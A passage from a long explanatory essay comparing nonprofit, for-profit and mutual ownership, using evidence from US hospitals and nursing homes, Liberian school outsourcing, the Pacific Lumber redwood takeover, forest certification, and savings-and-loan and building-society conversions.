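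One explanation is that nonprofits would like to offer the same lucrative services but cannot raise the money for the equipment. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, a working paper on the same period, compared that explanation with the possibility that the hospitals have different aims, and found that the second fitted the data better. This is some of the better evidence for the claim that nonprofits pursue aims of their own, although it also shows that they differ from government hospitals, which provide most of the unprofitable services.

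The pattern has lasted. Horwitz and Austin Nichols repeated the analysis with survey data for 2014 to 2019 (summarised on the blog Healthcare Economist, 2022). For-profits were much more likely than other hospitals to offer lucrative heart surgery for adults, Healthcare Dive reported. According to Medical Economics, Horwitz and Nichols did not conclude that any type of ownership had the better mix of services. A town may need more heart surgery, and a for-profit may reasonably skip a service that a nearby public hospital already provides.

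Location complicates all these comparisons. Ferguson cites a 1994 study by Edward Norton and Douglas Staiger, which found that for-profit and nonprofit hospitals in the same area served equal numbers of uninsured patients. Nonprofits served more nationally, but only because the two types of hospital were in different places. A for-profit hospital can avoid poor patients without turning anyone away if it builds where few of them live.

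### How quickly hospitals grow and shrink

Hospital beds provide the most direct test of the claim that nonprofits are slow. Between 1980 and 1999, the number of days Americans spent in short-stay hospitals fell by 45%, but the number of beds fell by only 25%. Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (2003), in *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry*, suspected that nonprofits were keeping the empty beds.

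Their argument is that a nonprofit has no owners to push it to close unused wards. A for-profit with half-empty wards disappoints its shareholders, and a raider may buy the company and close the wards. A nonprofit's managers face neither risk, so they can put every surplus dollar back into the hospital and draw on savings when the surplus disappears. They may even see this as their duty. The doctors who practise there will also resist closing wards, because their incomes depend on them. Hansmann and colleagues called such organisations capital traps, and gave savings banks, many of which were mutuals, as an earlier example.

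They expected religious nonprofits to behave differently from secular ones, because a church often acts much as an owner would. It has some control over its hospital and has other things it could spend the money on. The same applies to a city that owns a public hospital.

To test this, they looked at how hospital capacity serving 12,753 urban zip codes changed between 1985 and 1994. They used the number of elderly residents to measure demand, and compared zip codes within the same metropolitan area so that differences between, say, Florida and Ohio would not distort the result. The table gives the raw change in beds over those years, and then the estimated effect of a 10% change in the elderly population.

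| Type of hospital | Change in beds, 1985–94 | Effect of a 10% fall in elderly population | Effect of a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | −21.4% | −1.5% | +0.3% |
| Public | −29.6% | −1.1% | +0.5% |
| Religious nonprofit | −32.5% | −1.1% | +0.2% |
| Secular nonprofit | −20.0% | −0.4% | +0.2% |

After accounting for changes in demand, the researchers found that secular nonprofits cut beds less than a third as much as for-profits did. The raw figures show almost no difference between the two, but nonprofits tended to be in places that already had far too many beds and so had more reason to cut.

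Religious nonprofits were closer to for-profits than to secular nonprofits. All nonprofits are banned from paying out a surplus, so the ban alone cannot explain why the secular ones were so slow. Whether someone outside the hospital wanted the money back seems to have mattered too.

For-profit hospitals also cut beds much faster in markets dominated by a few hospitals than in other markets, but secular nonprofits did not. Hansmann and colleagues suggest that a dominant hospital gains more from removing spare beds, but only if it puts profit ahead of size.

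For-profit and nonprofit hospitals differed little in growth, and public hospitals expanded most. That is weak support for the claim that for-profits act quickly, though few hospitals had much reason to expand in a shrinking industry. Two older studies cited by Hansmann and colleagues found that for-profits had a larger market share where the population had recently grown fast. The researchers attributed this largely to nonprofits' difficulty in raising money quickly. Before 1966, the for-profit share rose during such booms and then fell back as nonprofits caught up, partly through for-profits converting into nonprofits.

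Conversions also went both ways in the later period. Between 1985 and 1994, 37 secular nonprofits became for-profits and 22 for-profits became secular nonprofits, probably because their profits were falling.

It is harder to say whether slow closure is a fault. Empty beds cost money, and Kessler and McClellan had found earlier that elderly heart-attack patients had higher bills and death rates in areas with many beds per patient. But beds are expensive to rebuild if demand returns, and people in a shrinking district still need a hospital. Hansmann and colleagues leaned towards encouraging nonprofits to leave. They suggested withdrawing tax exemptions from those that give little free care, or ending nonprofit directors' right to turn down a buyer.

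### A payment that changed for everyone

The studies so far all compare organisations that differ in many ways besides legal form, and better methods may well shrink the gaps. In *Hospital Ownership and Financial Performance*, Shen, Eggleston and colleagues (2005) examined research on American hospitals' finances since 1990 and found that studies with weaker methods tended to report larger differences between the forms.

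A sudden change in policy allows a stronger test, because researchers can compare each hospital before and after it. In 1990 California began paying supplements, totaling more than $1 billion a year, to hospitals that treated a disproportionate share of poor patients. This made it profitable to treat many patients whom hospitals had previously found unattractive. If nonprofits were more devoted to the poor than for-profits were, they should already have been treating these patients, or should at least have spent the new money on their care.

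Mark Duggan compared how the hospitals responded. *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, NBER's summary of his work, reports that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals reacted "in the same way" for practical purposes. According to Ferguson's account, both admitted more of the patients who brought extra money and left other uninsured people to the public hospitals. Neither used the revenue to improve care for the poor, and most of it went into financial assets.

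The nondistribution constraint does not prevent such saving, and Duggan concluded that the nonprofits were no more altruistic than the for-profits.

Public hospitals responded much less to the new incentive than other hospitals did, because the local governments that owned them could cut their funding when the extra revenue arrived. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, since the owner makes up a hospital's losses and takes away its gains.

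Duggan's study is the best evidence against the idea that nonprofits are not motivated by money, but it covers only one programme in one state. It also tests how hospitals responded to financial incentives, not how well they cared for patients. Nonprofits could pursue the same subsidies as for-profits and still employ more nurses.

Duggan's study also appears to conflict with Horwitz's, which found for-profits more responsive to profitability than nonprofits. Both may be right. Horwitz studied which services a hospital offers, and a board's aims might affect a decision to open or close a whole department. Duggan studied which patients hospitals admitted when the reward for admitting them was very large and obvious.

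### Using distance to correct for who goes where

Patients choose nursing homes partly based on their health and finances, so a simple comparison of nonprofit and for-profit homes is unreliable. They also tend to choose a home nearby, so researchers can use distance to address this problem.

Suppose two groups of patients are alike except that the first lives closer to a nonprofit nursing home and the second closer to a for-profit one. In this invented example, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second enter a nonprofit, and 18% of the first group and 19.5% of the second are back in hospital within a month. The first group's use of nonprofits is 30 points higher, and its readmission rate is 1.5 points lower. If nothing else separates the groups, entering a nonprofit cuts a patient's chance of readmission by 1.5/0.3 = 5 percentage points. Because the calculation groups patients by where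 they live rather than by which home they chose, their reasons for choosing do not bias it.

David Grabowski and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Effect of nursing home ownership on the quality of post-acute care*. They studied US patients who entered nursing homes to recover after a hospital stay between January 2004 and June 2005. Those in nonprofit homes had fewer hospital readmissions within 30 days, and their mobility, pain and everyday functioning improved more. So the nonprofit advantage in nursing homes does not seem to come only from having patients who are easier to treat.

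The method fails if distance is related to health for some reason other than the choice of home. For example, nonprofit homes might cluster in prosperous districts, where people recover better anyway. The result also applies only to patients whose choice depends on distance, and it may not extend to residents who live in a home for years, since they are not much like short-stay patients.

Private-equity firms are a further test because they have unusually strong reasons to raise profits quickly. They buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a gain within a few years. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta studied American nursing homes bought by such firms in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024). After the purchases, the homes admitted healthier patients, which alone would have lowered their death rates. Using the distance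 between patients and nursing homes to correct for this, the authors estimated that private-equity ownership raised short-stay Medicare patients' mortality by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

Most of the homes that private-equity firms bought were already for-profit, so the study provides little evidence about the average gap between nonprofit and for-profit homes. It does show how much can change when one kind of for-profit owner replaces another. The effect is several times the 2% gap in hospital deaths, though the patients and settings differ too much for an exact comparison.

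### Schools by lottery in Liberia

A lottery controls for selection more completely than distance does. In 2016 the Liberian government randomly chose 93 public primary schools from a larger group and handed them to eight private operators, some for-profit and others nonprofit. The rest stayed under ordinary government management. Mauricio Romero, Justin Sandefur and Wayne Sandholtz (2020) reported the results in *Outsourcing Education*.

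After one school year, pupils in the outsourced schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and mathematics, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. But the operators received $50 per pupil on top of the $50 the government was already spending, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of private management from the effect of more money.

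The lottery also did not show whether for-profits or nonprofits run schools better. It decided which schools got a private operator, but it did not randomly assign those schools to for-profits or nonprofits, and the operators worked in different parts of the country. The differences in results between operators were large and significant, although all the operators had the same basic task.

The largest operator, Bridge International Academies, was a for-profit company. Its contract allowed it to limit class sizes and replace teachers, and it moved surplus pupils and weaker teachers to other government schools. The researchers had sampled pupils from the previous year's enrolment lists, so those who left still counted in Bridge's scores, and removing them could not improve its measured result. But neighbouring schools still had to take them in. Hart and colleagues had warned about this kind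 of harm in their work on prisons.

The worst scandal involved More Than Me, an American charity that was one of the eight operators. In 2018 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a co-founder of the charity had raped girls at its own school in Monrovia. The abuse happened before the outsourcing programme began and outside the schools in the lottery. Whoever runs a school, preventing such abuse requires people who check on staff and safe ways for children to report it.

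*Beyond Short-Term Learning Gains* (Romero and Sandefur, 2022) reports results from the same schools after three years. The gain in test scores had levelled off at about 0.2 standard deviations. The share of pupils who experienced corporal punishment was 4.6 percentage points lower, from a base of 51%, but the dropout rate was 3.3 points higher, from a base of 15%. The programme had not reduced sexual abuse. A government that looked only at test scores would have missed the higher dropout rate and the continuing abuse.

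### Neighbours and payment rules

Average differences between nonprofits and for-profits of a few per cent in hospital deaths, or around 10% in nursing-home staffing and pressure ulcers, are a poor guide to any particular organisation. Religious and secular nonprofit hospitals behaved quite differently when demand fell, and for-profit nursing homes became markedly worse after a change of owner. A patient who knew only the legal form of two nursing homes would have a slightly better than even chance of picking the better one, so it would help to ask about their nurses too.

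Nearby competitors are one source of this variation. Duggan's follow-up to his California study, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), found that nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours responded significantly more to the new payments than those with few. Financial hardship did not explain the difference. The make-up of nonprofit boards also varied by area, in a way that supported his view that for-profit neighbours make a nonprofit more interested in profit.

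Healthcare Dive reported that Horwitz and Nichols found something similar in their later data, with nonprofit and government hospitals also leaning towards profitable services where for-profits had a larger share of the market. A nonprofit that loses well-insured heart patients to a competitor has less money to spend on everyone else, so it may have to compete for those patients.

The influence might also run the other way, because for-profits choose where to build and presumably prefer places with plenty of well-insured patients. Nonprofits in those places would find the same services profitable even if no for-profit had ever arrived. Duggan's evidence is less open to this objection because he studied how hospitals reacted to an outside change, but the for-profits had still chosen their locations beforehand.

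If competition leads nonprofits to copy for-profits, side-by-side comparisons may understate how much for-profits change an industry. A researcher comparing the two in a city where this has happened would find little difference and might conclude that ownership doesn't matter, even though the arrival of for-profits changed how the city's nonprofit hospitals operate.

In 1984 Medicare, the public insurer for elderly Americans, stopped reimbursing hospitals for whatever they spent and began paying a fixed amount based on the patient's diagnosis. The 2002 meta-analysis found no significant difference in the gap between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals before and after the change, though most of its data came from the later period. The change could have made for-profits more dangerous, because a fixed payment rewards a hospital for spending less on each patient.

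Payment rules can affect a hospital's behavior more than whether it is nonprofit or for-profit. California paid hospitals extra based on how many poor patients they treated. Private hospitals of both kinds responded by admitting more of these patients, but they did not improve their care, and infant mortality in the state did not fall. Elsewhere in the country, hospital deaths fell where more of this kind of subsidy was spent on patients.

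## Logging: takeovers, certification and conservation owners

The Pacific Lumber Company cut redwoods in Humboldt County, northern California, for more than a century. In 1986 Maxxam, a company run by the Texas financier Charles Hurwitz, bought it with borrowed money and doubled its logging. Pacific Lumber was a for-profit before and after the sale, so the case offers no comparison between nonprofits and for-profits. But it shows how much a for-profit's conduct can change with its owner, and how well outside rules worked when that happened.

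### The old company

Journalists often described the old Pacific Lumber as a family firm that loved its trees. Its harvest was certainly modest. According to the California Supreme Court's *Environmental Protection and Information Center v. California Department of Forestry* (2008), the company historically cut about 120 million board feet a year. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.)

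Pacific Lumber's reasons for caution were less admirable than the legend suggests. *Ancient redwoods and the politics of finance*, by the finance professors DeAngelo and DeAngelo (1998), is the main challenge to the legend. Kanner (2000) sets out many of their figures in *Redwoods, Junk Bonds, and Tools of Cosa Nostra*. He is a partisan source, since his law firm represented Pacific Lumber, but the figures are specific. The founding family held one of nine board seats, and the shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The company had already logged 91% of its ancient forest and was felling another 1,200 acres of it a year.

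Tax law explains some of the selective cutting. Kanner wrote in the Los Angeles Business Journal that until 1978, California exempted forest land from property tax once its owner had cut 70% of the timber. Pacific Lumber cut just that share, and returned to some clear-cutting after the state repealed the rule.

The managers also underestimated how much timber they owned. They had commissioned no independent survey since 1956, and later surveys found 45% more old-growth timber than they had believed. Hurwitz had the forest surveyed from the air before he bid. Some of the company's restraint therefore came from this error, and better-informed managers might have cut faster without a takeover.

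### What the takeover changed

Harvests rose soon after Maxxam took control. The court's figures show the change, and also how the state later settled on a lower limit.

| Period or proposal | Million board feet a year |
|---|---|
| Before the takeover | about 120 |
| Average, 1987–1997 | 250 |
| Company's proposal for the following decade, 1998 | 233.5 |
| State forestry department's first figure, February 1999 | 136.65 |
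| Level the state approved, 1 March 1999 | 178.8 |

The usual explanation for the faster logging is debt. According to Kanner, Maxxam borrowed $750 million for the purchase, much of it through high-interest "junk" bonds. The California Supreme Court wrote that Pacific Lumber cut old growth faster to pay off this debt, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the company acknowledged this.

DeAngelo and DeAngelo accept that Maxxam decided to double the old-growth harvest, but calculate that it could have paid the interest on its debt without doing so. The old company had little debt and paid large dividends, so the new owner could put that money towards interest. Interest is also tax-deductible. At a tax rate of 40%, for example, $100 of profit can cover $100 of interest but only $60 of dividends. Maxxam could also sell assets unrelated to lumber and draw on a pension fund that held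 $50–60 million more than it needed. In their account, Maxxam cut more because cutting was profitable and there was more timber than the old managers had thought.

The two explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest. A company may use extra timber money to pay its lenders even if it could have found the money elsewhere. The debt may not have forced the extra logging, but the change of owner still led to it. The takeover resembles the one in Hart and Zingales's model of amoral drift, except that some of the bidder's profit came from timber the sellers did not know they had.

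DeAngelo and DeAngelo also conclude that the takeover was not to blame for the threat to the Headwaters Forest, the largest ancient redwood forest in private hands. Kanner explains that at the old rate of felling, the company would have cut all its old growth by 1999, or by 2009 at the latest, allowing for the uncounted trees. That calculation assumes that the endangered-species lawsuits that later stopped Maxxam would not have disturbed the old managers' logging over those two decades. Their smaller harvest would also have given the lawsuits more time to take effect. But a slower and more popular company might never have provoked the outrage that led the government to buy the forest.

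### Six years over 319 acres

Since its Forest Practice Act of 1973, California has required loggers to get a plan approved before they fell trees. In February 1988 Pacific Lumber submitted two plans, for 82 and 237 acres of virgin forest. Justice Baxter (1994) recounts what followed in *Sierra Club v. State Bd. of Forestry*.

The state forestry department asked for a survey of seven kinds of wildlife, including the spotted owl and the marbled murrelet, a seabird that nests in old trees. Pacific Lumber refused, arguing that the written rules did not require new surveys and that agreeing would set a bad precedent. The department rejected both logging plans. The company appealed to the state Board of Forestry, which overruled the department in June 1988 even though the board admitted it could not tell whether the logging would do significant harm.

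Two nonprofits, the Sierra Club and the Environmental Protection Information Center, then sued the board. A trial judge sent the plans back for clearer findings. The board still had no surveys, but it declared that there would be no significant harm. The judge accepted this, but an appeal court halted the logging while it considered the case and then ruled for the nonprofits. In July 1994 the state's highest court unanimously agreed and cancelled the approval.

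Outsiders can rarely sue a company's directors for neglecting the public interest, but in this case environmental law let them challenge the agency that had approved the company's plans. They needed that right because the regulatory board had the power to demand the missing facts and chose not to use it.

Species law did more to protect particular groves. In the 1990s, litigation under state and federal law barred Pacific Lumber from cutting a stand where murrelets lived. The company responded with lawsuits claiming that the state and federal governments had in effect taken its land without paying. The Los Angeles Times' *State's Top Court Upholds Ban on Logging in 2 Redwood Groves* reported that the state's highest court also left in place a logging ban on two groves, one of them part of Headwaters.

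Despite this, the company's harvest averaged more than twice its old level over the eleven years to 1997. The law could protect a grove once someone had shown that a rare bird lived there, but it was much weaker at limiting the pace of logging across 200,000 acres. By 1999 the Forest Practice Act was widely regarded as a failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Headwaters a Case Study in Forest Policy Failure* (1999).

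### Buying the forest

In 1995 Pacific Lumber ended a voluntary halt to logging in Headwaters, and large protests followed. Senator Dianne Feinstein mediated an agreement in 1996 under which the public would buy the forest and the company would accept a habitat conservation plan for its other land. Under such a plan, a landowner protects some habitat in exchange for permission to harm some members of a protected species while logging.

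Hayes led the final negotiations for the federal government and describes them in *Saving the Headwaters Forest* (2000). Congress provided $250 million and California $130 million for about 7,500 acres, or roughly $50,000 an acre. The federal money was set to lapse at midnight on 1 March 1999.

In the summer of 1998 the company refinanced its debt, apparently without telling the federal negotiators. It had reportedly assured its lenders that the draft logging limits would not change much. California's legislature then demanded wider strips of uncut forest beside streams, and federal scientists tightened the plan further after receiving 18,000 public comments. Because its debt payments depended on the looser draft, the company asked the government to guarantee a minimum harvest, but the government refused.

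On 26 February Pacific Lumber's board rejected the deal, just after the state forestry department estimated the permitted harvest at a level at which the company expected to lose money. Over the weekend, state and federal wildlife scientists argued that the estimate was too low. On Monday Maxxam's shares fell by about 20%, and that night the parties signed and recorded the sale four minutes before the deadline. The shareholders evidently wanted the deal more than the lenders did, which suggests that debt was by then a bigger obstacle to conservation than the pursuit of profit.

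The plan for the remaining 210,000 acres put about 7,700 acres of murrelet habitat off limits. It also made Pacific Lumber pay for an independent monitor with unrestricted access to its logging. The company had to post $2 million as security and faced fines of up to $200,000 for a single illegally felled tree. These terms were far more specific than the general duties corporate law places on directors, though Hayes's account favours the deal he negotiated.

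Kanner objects to how the government acquired the forest. He argues that the owner had the right to log the land until the government paid for it, and that officials could have taken it at once through compulsory purchase and let a court set the price. Meanwhile, a federal banking regulator was suing Hurwitz over a failed Texas savings bank. An internal memo shows that officials had discussed giving up those claims as part of a trade for the redwoods. Kanner sees this as coercion. Even a reader who wanted the trees saved might worry about a regulator using an unrelated lawsuit to bargain for land.

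### Bankruptcy and a new owner

Pacific Lumber was still in debt, and the logging limits stayed in place. Before it went bankrupt, the company asked to log closer to streams and warned that it might fail. Environmentalists accused it of exaggerating its troubles to pressure regulators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bankruptcy Threat With an Edge*.

Pacific Lumber filed for bankruptcy in January 2007. Chief Judge Jones's opinion in *In the Matter of the Pacific Lumber Co* (2009) reports that in the 1998 refinancing the company had moved more than 200,000 acres into a subsidiary, which sold $867.2 million in notes backed by the land. That was more than Maxxam had borrowed to buy the company, so twelve years of heavy cutting had not reduced the debt. The subsidiary still owed the noteholders about $740 million when it failed, and the bankruptcy court valued the timberland at no more than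 $510 million (Jones, 2009).

The noteholders wanted to put the land up for sale, but the court approved a plan from the Mendocino Redwood Company, a competitor, and Marathon, a fund that had lent to Pacific Lumber. Together they put in $580 million. Mendocino took 85% of the new business and managed it, and the noteholders received about $514 million in cash. Any new owner needed approval from the agencies that enforced the conservation plan, so the conservation plan remained in effect after the company that had signed it was gone.

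Nine days after the bankruptcy court confirmed the sale in July 2008, the California Supreme Court ruled that the state had never validly approved Pacific Lumber's 1999 harvest plan. The environmental groups and a steelworkers' union had filed their challenges more than nine years earlier, and the ruling came too late to affect the company they had sued.

The successor, Humboldt Redwood Company, is also a for-profit. The family that founded the clothing chain Gap owns most of Humboldt Redwood's parent company. Humboldt Redwood has a policy of leaving old-growth trees standing and sells timber under the label of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a nonprofit that writes rules for loggers. The land has therefore had a cautious for-profit owner, then an aggressive one, then another cautious one.

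### Rules written by a nonprofit

Someone buying a plank cannot tell how the logger treated the forest. Hansmann's theory of contract failure describes this kind of hidden quality. Under certification, a nonprofit sets the standards and the logger stays for-profit. Environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. A company that wants the FSC label hires an accredited auditor, who inspects the forest and returns every year.

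The FSC's members vote in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, divided equally between members from richer and poorer countries, so timber companies cannot win by recruiting more members. A proposal needs a majority in every chamber. A ban supported by 90% of the environmental chamber, 80% of the social chamber and 45% of the economic chamber would fail, despite average support of more than 70%.

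That makes the rules hard for any one interest to capture and slow to change. The full membership normally meets only every three years. In 2014 it voted to protect most of the large unbroken forests in certified areas, and in 2022 it was still voting on how to do so. From 2017, a stopgap rule limited logging to 20% of the unbroken forest in each certified area.

The American timber industry's trade association launched a quicker alternative, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), in the mid-1990s and made participation a condition of membership. At first, companies reported on themselves and outside audits were optional. The SFI later became an independent nonprofit, with a board divided among environmental, social and economic members. Environmental groups still criticise it as too lenient, for instance because it allows clear-cuts averaging up to 120 acres. Both schemes are now nonprofits,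 but they differ in who wrote the first rules and who can block a change. In both, the logger pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too strict.

### What certification has achieved

Logging companies choose whether to seek certification, and the careful ones qualify most easily. A fair evaluation therefore has to separate the effect of certification from existing differences between the companies that seek it and those that don't.

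In *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter matched FSC-certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and compared how forest clearing changed in each group after certification. They could not detect any effect, though they noted that errors in measuring deforestation might have hidden one. *Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon* (2023), by Jimena Rico-Straffon and colleagues, covered 2002 to 2018 and also found no significant effect on forest loss.

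Certification had a better result in Indonesia. Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, estimated that it cut deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 but slightly increased the area of small gaps inside the forest.

Where loggers take only a few trees per acre, their roads often do more damage than the felling because hunters use them, so clearing may be the wrong thing to measure. For *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Joeri Zwerts and colleagues set up camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified. The cameras took 1.3 million photographs and recorded mammals about 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions, and mammals heavier than 100 kg about 2.7 times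 as often. FSC rules require companies to control hunting, for example by closing old roads and searching vehicles, which fits the larger gap for the animals that hunters prize.

The study's weakness is that nobody had counted the animals before certification. The researchers paired neighbouring concessions with similar surroundings, but the certified companies might have controlled hunting even without certification. Even so, the African result is more encouraging than the Mexican one. The two are compatible because certification may do little to stop land clearing by farmers, which logging companies often do not control, and still change how the companies manage their own roads.

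### Conservation groups as owners

Nonprofit ownership might be the simplest way to protect a forest, if nonprofits hold to their purpose. Several have bought working forests and still sell timber from them. In 2004 the Conservation Fund, an American nonprofit, bought nearly 24,000 acres of heavily logged redwood and fir along the Garcia River, south of Pacific Lumber's land. It cuts lightly while the forest recovers and covers some of its costs by selling timber and carbon credits. It has no shareholders who might prefer a faster harvest, and no bidder can take it over by buying shares.

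Such groups can also act quickly. In 2007 The Nature Conservancy, one of the world's largest conservation charities, paid $110 million for 161,000 acres in New York's Adirondack Mountains. It agreed to keep supplying wood to the local paper mill, and over the following years it sold much of the land to the state and to a Danish pension fund, with restrictions on development. Good credit and a large donor base helped it move faster than the state, which took years to find the money for its share.

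The Conservancy's record in Texas is less flattering. In 1995 the oil company Mobil gave it land on Galveston Bay that was one of the last homes of the endangered Attwater's prairie chicken. The charity had a new gas well drilled there in 1999, planning to spend the proceeds on conservation. After the *Washington Post* exposed the arrangement in 2003, the charity promised not to drill on its preserves again. Another well followed in 2007, and the charity said its existing lease left it no choice. By the end of 2012 the birds had gone from the preserve. Drilling there was an odd risk for a conservation charity to take, though it may not have caused the loss, because the birds were already close to extinction in the wild.

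This could happen without anyone at the Conservancy profiting personally. The nondistribution constraint kept the money inside the organisation, where it could pay for other good work, which made the trade easier to justify.

Carbon credits raise a subtler problem, because they can pay owners to preserve forests they would never have logged. Suppose a forest stores 100 tonnes of carbon per acre, and its owner claims that he would log it down to 60 without payment. He can sell credits for the other 40 tonnes per acre, which the buyer uses to offset its own pollution. If he would have left the forest alone anyway, the payment prevents no emissions and the buyer's pollution is not offset. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that the Conservancy had helped to sell credits on this basis for forests that were in little danger, some of them already owned by conservation groups. The Conservancy said its projects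 followed the accepted accounting rules, and began an internal review the next year.

Following the rules is a fair defence against a charge of fraud, but the rules may have been too generous. They also put a conservation charity in an awkward position, because the more certain it is that the charity would never cut its trees, the less its credits help the climate. A timber company that was about to log could more credibly claim that its credits prevented emissions.

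### Why outsiders could act in time

Felling is hard to hide. In 1987 an activist hiked through Pacific Lumber's northern groves, gave Headwaters its name and began to publicise it. Anyone could check his claims by counting stumps or looking at aerial photographs. Safeguards worked less well where the damage was harder to see. For example, hunting in Central African logging concessions went largely unmeasured until researchers installed hundreds of cameras.

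Logging is also slow enough to contest. The company had to file a plan before felling, which told opponents when and where it would cut, and a judge could halt the work while the case continued. That power mattered because a six-year lawsuit is useless if the trees are felled before it ends. Pacific Lumber's overall harvest was not paused, and the company kept cutting at about double its old rate during those years.

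Much of the damage can also be repaired. Redwoods regrow, and more than half of the Headwaters reserve is previously logged land that the public bought to restore. A new owner can therefore correct many of the last one's mistakes, but cannot replace trees that were 1,000 or 2,000 years old. Those trees had to be protected before they were cut, and the decisive protections were the injunctions and, in the end, the $380 million purchase.

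## Finance: mutuals, savings banks and shareholder-owned firms

Lenders are useful for comparing legal forms because many of them have switched from one to another. American savings and loans, also called thrifts, take deposits and lend mostly to people buying homes. Some are mutuals, which belong to their depositors, and others belong to shareholders. Both kinds have operated under the same regulations for decades, and many mutuals have converted to shareholder ownership. Two crises, in the 1980s and from 2007, exposed the thrifts that had taken too much risk.

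### Why a losing bet can pay a lender's owners

Suppose a thrift has $100 to lend, $95 from depositors and $5 from its owners. If it lends carefully, it makes a profit of $1. It could instead lend to property developers, with an equal chance of gaining $10 or losing $12. The risky loans lose $1 on average, so someone using only her own money would not make them.

The thrift's owners have limited liability, so they can lose only what they put in. The table shows what their stake would be worth if they put in $5 and if they put in $15.

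| Owners' money | Careful lending | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $6 | $15 | $0 | $7.50 |
| $15 | $16 | $25 | $3 | $14 |

With $5 at stake, the owners do better by gambling. If the gamble fails, the thrift has $88 and owes depositors $95, and the government's deposit insurer pays the missing $7. The depositors are safe either way, so they have no reason to withdraw or demand more interest. With $15 at stake, the owners bear the whole loss and prefer careful lending. Regulators therefore require a minimum level of capital, the part of a lender's funding that absorbs losses before depositors do.

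The temptation is greatest once the capital is gone, because the owners have nothing left to lose. They may also take money out while they can. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) cites an earlier finding that insolvent and nearly insolvent thrifts kept paying dividends during the savings and loan crisis.

Managers of a mutual have less to gain from a gamble. They own no shares that would rise in value if it succeeded, and they would lose their jobs if it made the mutual fail. No bidder can buy the mutual and replace them for being too cautious. The theory therefore predicts that mutuals will be safer, though the absence of takeovers may also protect wasteful managers.

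### American thrifts that converted

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, tested this prediction on thrifts between 1982 and 1988. Profits varied more at the shareholder-owned thrifts than at the mutuals. Thrifts that converted to shareholder ownership then put more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable. The second result is more persuasive because it comes from comparing the same thrifts before and after they converted.

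*A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) looks more closely at two thrifts that were similar until 1983. One converted to shareholder ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy, which eventually ruined it, but its controlling shareholders still received large payments. This roughly fits the prediction from the example above, although a single pair could differ for many reasons.

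From the mid-1970s to the early 1990s, mutual thrifts that were short of capital converted in order to raise it, according to *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts* by Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox. Their later troubles might therefore have come from their earlier weakness rather than from converting. But Simons (1992) found that converted thrifts in New England took more risk and failed more often than mutuals, even though they had very high capital. This counts against the idea that only weak thrifts went wrong after converting. It also suggests that capital alone does not ensure careful lending, perhaps because managers with new money are in a hurry to lend it.

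Jahera (2006), however, compared thrifts' finances before and after conversion and found no significant changes. *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management* found that thrifts that converted reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates. Its explanation is that firms shed risks that earn them nothing so that they can take more of the risks that earn a return.

Balla and colleagues studied how 1,160 thrifts with less than $10 billion in assets, 743 of them mutuals, fared in the housing crash. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3% of the mutuals failed, compared with 11.5% of the shareholder-owned thrifts. Part of that gap reflects differences in capital, earnings and local conditions. For a thrift with average characteristics, the predicted chance of failure was about 2.5%, and treating every thrift as shareholder-owned raised it by 1.9 percentage points.

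Unlike ordinary home loans, loans for construction and land development predicted failure in this sample. During the boom, mutuals increased the share of their assets in these loans by about 1.8 percentage points less than shareholder-owned thrifts did. Mutuals also grew more slowly and were less likely to use deposits bought through brokers. On a fourth measure of risk, the difference disappeared once Balla and colleagues accounted for thrifts that had closed or merged before the boom ended. The sample leaves out giants such as Washington Mutual, a converted thrift that collapsed in 2008.

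This safety comes with limited access to capital, since most mutuals can add capital only by retaining profits. A 1987 law let them create holding companies that sell a minority of their shares to outsiders. Sixty-seven thrifts in the sample had done so by 2006, and only one failed. Mutuals that converted fully to shareholder ownership after the early 1990s usually already had plenty of capital. Crofton and colleagues conclude that these conversions transferred value from members to insiders and outside investors.

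### Britain's building societies

Building societies are Britain's mutual home lenders. A 1986 law allowed them to become banks, and ten of the fifteen largest gave up mutual status between 1989 and 2000, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them. Members approved the conversions, typically in return for a windfall of cash or shares. Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell point out in *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies* that none of the ten survives as an independent company.

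People often cite that record as ten failures, but it is less damning than it sounds. Four of the ten never traded as independent banks, because another bank or a converted society bought them. The BSA's *List of demutualised building societies*, from the mutuals' own trade association, gives the fate of the six that floated on the stock market:

| Society | Became a bank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
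| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in October 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged into HBOS in 2001; Lloyds agreed to take over HBOS in September 2008 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | Nationalised in February 2008 |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | Government nationalised its mortgages in September 2008 |

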